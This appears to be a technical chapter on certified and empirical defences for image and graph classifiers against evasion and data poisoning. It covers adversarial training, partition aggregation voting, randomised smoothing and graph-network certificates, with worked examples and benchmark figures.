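In the four-pixel classifier, the worst change under an L-infinity budget of ε lowers the lead of "cat" by ε times the sum of the parameters' absolute values. That sum is 6, so a budget of 0.1 lowers the lead from 0.5 to −0.1. One ordinary learning step of size 1 on the cat image raises the lead to 0.91 but also raises the sum to 6.04, so "cat" leads by 0.31 after the worst change. Taking the same step on the altered image instead raises the lead to 1.07 and lowers the sum to 5.84, so "cat" leads by 0.48 after the worst change.

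Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training problem. Poisoning reverses this order, with training inside the attacker's search. Adversarial training looks for the worst input near each training example but assumes the examples and their labels are correct, so its formula includes no protection against bad training data.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the best model on RobustBench in April 2026 classified 73.71% of images correctly under the strongest known attack and 93.68% correctly when they were unaltered. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. Accuracy under attack is 44.04% for the network from Mądry and colleagues and 0% for an ordinarily trained network.

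MeanSparse adds an operator to an already trained network to suppress small variations inside it. The resulting model scores higher than the top-ranked model under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but ranks second because a gradient attack adapted to its unusual layers lowered its score to 73.10%.

The ImageNet leaderboard uses half that budget, 4/255, so its figures aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top model, another version of MeanSparse, has an accuracy of 62.12% under AutoAttack and 78.80% on unaltered photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% and 60.1% for two other models from the leaderboard. The second paper used only 1,000 photographs, which leaves a margin of error of about three points, so these results don't show which model is best.

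These may not be the best ImageNet results. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang et al. (2024) trained on over a billion pictures from the web and beat the previous record by 11.4 percentage points, so their model probably scores well above 62%. The newest model in Bunzel's review of the leaderboard dates from 2024.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered photographs. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinarily trained model of the same design and found the robust models 8.5 points less accurate on average.

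None of these figures applies outside the budget. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust models disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' labels. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time. This is weak evidence by itself, because each choice matched exactly one of the two models, so the average had to be 50%. But 17 other robust models agreed with individual participants only 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time. A model can be stable around ordinary photographs and still separate categories differently than people do.

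### Fifty models and a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a defence against poisoning that comes with a proof:

1. Divide the training data into k parts. Each item's part depends only on the item itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and use the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with no randomness that could differ between runs.
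3. Let all k models classify the input, and output the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class that comes first in the list of classes wins.

An attacker who inserts or removes one item changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Altering an item counts as two changes because it removes the old version and inserts a new one, possibly into a different part.

Suppose there are 50 parts, and 30 models vote "cat" while 20 vote "dog". Each vote that switches from "cat" to "dog" closes the gap by two, so five switches produce a tie at 25. If "cat" comes first in the list, it wins the tie, and the prediction survives any five insertions or removals. If "dog" comes first, it survives only four. In both cases, it survives two altered items. The general formula for the number of insertions and removals is

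ρ = (n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + [c′ < c])) / 2, rounded down,

where n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, and [c′ < c] is 1 if the rival c′ comes earlier in the list and 0 otherwise.

The owner doesn't need clean data to compute this. If a model trained on a possibly poisoned set gives "cat" 30 votes and another label 20, and "cat" comes first in the list, then the answer would still be "cat" after undoing any five insertions or removals.

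On MNIST, Levine and Feizi guaranteed that inserting or removing more than 500 training images would not change the labels predicted for at least half of the test images. On CIFAR-10, the number was nine, which covers four altered images. The attacks on single CIFAR-10 photographs described earlier altered between 50 and 500 images, well beyond that guarantee. Splitting the training data into more parts would raise the maximum guarantee, which is about k/2 for k parts, but would leave each model less data to learn from.

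The guarantee is much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then train on all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. This version protected at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against over 300 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the method by reusing every training item in several models. The vote certificate assumes that a single poisoned item can always reverse a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) tightens the certificate by using knowledge of how the individual models respond. There may be little left to gain, because according to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition aggregation is within a constant factor of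 the best possible defence if the conjecture holds and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

### What a certificate promises

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. Randomised smoothing provides one against evasion. The owner adds random noise to a photograph many times, classifies every noisy copy and outputs the most common label. A small change to the photograph can only slightly alter how often each label comes up, because the noisy copies of the two versions overlap so much. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, no L2 change smaller than

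R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the output. Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies come out as 80% "cat", 15% "dog" and 5% "ambulance", R is about 0.47. In practice, the owner estimates the shares from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

The smoothing guarantee covers any wrong output for one photograph, but it holds only while the model's parameters stay the same, and poison could change the shares that smoothing relies on. The vote certificate covers one prediction under any poison of a given size, but only if the photograph is unaltered. One altered photograph might fool all 50 voting models, since separately trained models have partly the same decision boundaries.

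A guarantee against one chosen wrong class is at least as large as the guarantee against all wrong classes, and it can be much larger. In the smoothing example, with the 5% share for "ambulance" in place of p₂, "ambulance" can't overtake "cat" until the change reaches about 0.62. A change of 0.5 might therefore produce "dog" but can't produce "ambulance".

The difference is greater in the vote of 30 to 20. Suppose "ambulance" is a third class with no votes and comes last in the list. To win, it has to beat both "cat" and "dog". That takes at least 18 switched votes, 14 from "cat" and four from "dog", which leaves "cat" and "dog" with 16 each and "ambulance" with 18. The prediction therefore survives 17 insertions or removals by an attacker who needs "ambulance", but only five by an attacker who accepts any error.

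Guarantees don't carry over well between ways of measuring distance either. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents a network with a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes of up to 36/255. Under an L-infinity attack of 8/255, its accuracy was 21.0%. The L-infinity limit applies to each number in an image separately, and shifting all 3,072 of them by 8/255 makes an L2 change of about 1.74, roughly 12 times the certified distance.

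In the same comparison, proven accuracy is far lower than measured accuracy. For networks built to be certified at 8/255 in L-infinity, the best certified accuracy was about 35%, less than half of the 73.71% on the leaderboard. This is partly because those networks classified only about half of the unaltered images correctly.

A vote certificate can also cover backdoors, but only if the trigger fails on models trained on clean data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). If a sticker on a stop sign already fools those models, the certificate only guarantees that poison won't change the wrong answer.

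The number of victims matters as well. A guarantee about average accuracy doesn't protect any particular photograph, since one error in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.01 points. Certificates for single predictions have the opposite weakness, because they can make an indiscriminate attack look worse than it is. Suppose five models vote on three photographs, each of which gets three correct votes:

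| Photograph | Models that vote correctly |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 4 |

Switching one vote can change any of these three predictions, so none is certified against even one poisoned item. But no single model votes correctly on all three, so inserting or removing one item can cause at most two errors. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses this idea to build a collective certificate, which gives the smallest share of test items that stays correct when the attacker has a single budget for all of them.

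### Certificates for graphs

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, produced the first certificates for graph networks whose attacker changes node features before training. They start from the attacker's bilevel problem and simplify it:

1. Treat the network as infinitely wide. Training it then gives the same result as training a support vector machine, whose training problem is convex.
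2. Replace that training problem with its optimality conditions.
3. Work out how much the allowed feature changes can alter the similarity the machine computes between any two nodes. For a backdoor, let the victim node's own features change too.
4. Find the worst score the attacker could give the victim. If even that score has the right sign, no allowed attack can change the label.

The budget here limits the size of each change, while the vote certificate's budget limits the number of changed items. The method can therefore guarantee some predictions even if the attacker slightly alters every labelled node, whereas the vote certificate guarantees nothing in that case.

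Gosch and colleagues tested poisoning and backdoors, with the attacker controlling either labelled or unlabelled nodes. In all four settings, most graph networks had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignored links, at least for small changes. The amount of computation grows with the number of labelled nodes, so on real graphs they used only 10 or 20 per class. For a network of finite width, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough.

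*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) applies a similar approach to changed labels. It cites an attack on a small graph, a reduced version of Cora-ML, in which changing one label cut a graph convolutional network's accuracy by over 17%.

Citation networks have too few labels and links for partition aggregation, though it should suit larger graphs. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, split the 843 training labels of Cora-ML into 80 parts, which left each model with about ten labels for seven classes. Without any attack, the models' vote was close to 40% accurate, compared with 79% for one network trained on all the data. When the links are divided into more than 50 parts, hardly any nodes are still connected, and the models do about as well as a network that ignores links.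 Such a network is already immune to false links, so the certificate adds nothing.

They remedy this by letting each model fill in what is missing. The model spreads its few labels to neighbouring nodes, trains on the result and adds its most confident predictions as further labels. If the links have been divided among the models, it also adds links between nodes that it confidently puts in the same class. Each model uses only its own part of the data the attacker might have poisoned, so one changed label or link still affects only one vote.

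This raised accuracy without an attack to about 80% when they divided the labels, 76% when they divided the links and 67% when they divided both. The result for links is only slightly better than that of a network that ignores them, which reaches 73% to 74% on Cora-ML and PubMed. The method also relies on linked papers usually sharing a subject, and adding links takes too much computation on a graph as large as OGB-arXiv. But the method certifies ordinary networks of finite width, and dividing the links into 800 parts allows, in principle, guarantees against up to 400 changed links.

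### Using an evasion defence against poison

Adversarial training can weaken some poisoning attacks even though its formula assumes the training data is unpoisoned. Suppose the attacker marks every training photograph of a cat by raising a fifth pixel, which is otherwise black, to a brightness of 0.1. An ordinary model may rely on the mark and learn less about cats. If the owner uses adversarial training with a budget of 0.1, the inner attack can erase the mark at every step, so relying on it doesn't lower the loss. A white sticker with a brightness of 1 survives because the inner attack can only dim it to 0.9.

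The experiments roughly agree with this. Fowl and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training works well against several earlier attacks on whole datasets, including unlearnable examples. Against their own poison, it helped more than the other defences they tried but didn't restore the accuracy achieved with clean data. Adversarial training also lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91% even without poison, so an owner could lose more accuracy to the defence than to a weak attack.

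*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) gets better protection against poisoning by training the model on poisoned examples instead of ordinary evasion examples. The model's owner creates these examples during training and adds them to the batches. This method defended image classifiers against a variety of poisoning attacks.

Attackers can also adapt their poison to adversarial training. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes such poison and tests it against two variants of the defence, TRADES and MART. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports two successful attacks on adversarially trained models, both using correctly labelled poison. One controls the model's answer for a single chosen test item, and the other lowers accuracy on all test data by adding tiny stickers to the training images.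 Adversarial training is therefore a reasonable defence against faint poison that the defender has anticipated, but it does not justify claims of wider protection.

Smoothing has had mixed success against poisoning. Levine and Feizi describe a method that adds noise to the whole training set instead of the test photograph. On 13,007 MNIST images, its largest certificate covered a total L2 change of two pixels across all the images. Adding noise only to the labels worked better, but its certificates failed for most MNIST images at 200 changed labels, whereas partition aggregation reached over 600. Levine and Feizi's partition aggregation, which hides most of the training data from each model, grew out of an evasion defence that hides most of a photograph's pixels from the classifier.

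### What a robustness claim must state

To be usable, a claim has to specify the attacker's goal, the victims, the timing, the budget and the access it assumes. Here are two of the CIFAR-10 results above in that form:

| | RobustBench's top model | Levine and Feizi's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any change of label |
| Victims | All test images, each attacked separately | At least half of the test images, each considered separately |
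| Timing | After training on clean data | Before training, with the test image unaltered |
| Budget | 8/255 in L-infinity | Nine images inserted or removed |
| Access | Full access to the model | Unlimited |
| Result | 73.71% still correct | No attack can succeed |

Anyone who reports a measured result also has to name the attacks used, because a better attack can lower the figure, as happened to MeanSparse. A proof covers every attack within its budget, including future ones, but only if the owner uses the exact procedure it describes. For example, the guarantee for a vote among 50 networks trained on separate parts of the data doesn't hold if the owner instead trains one network on all the data for better accuracy.
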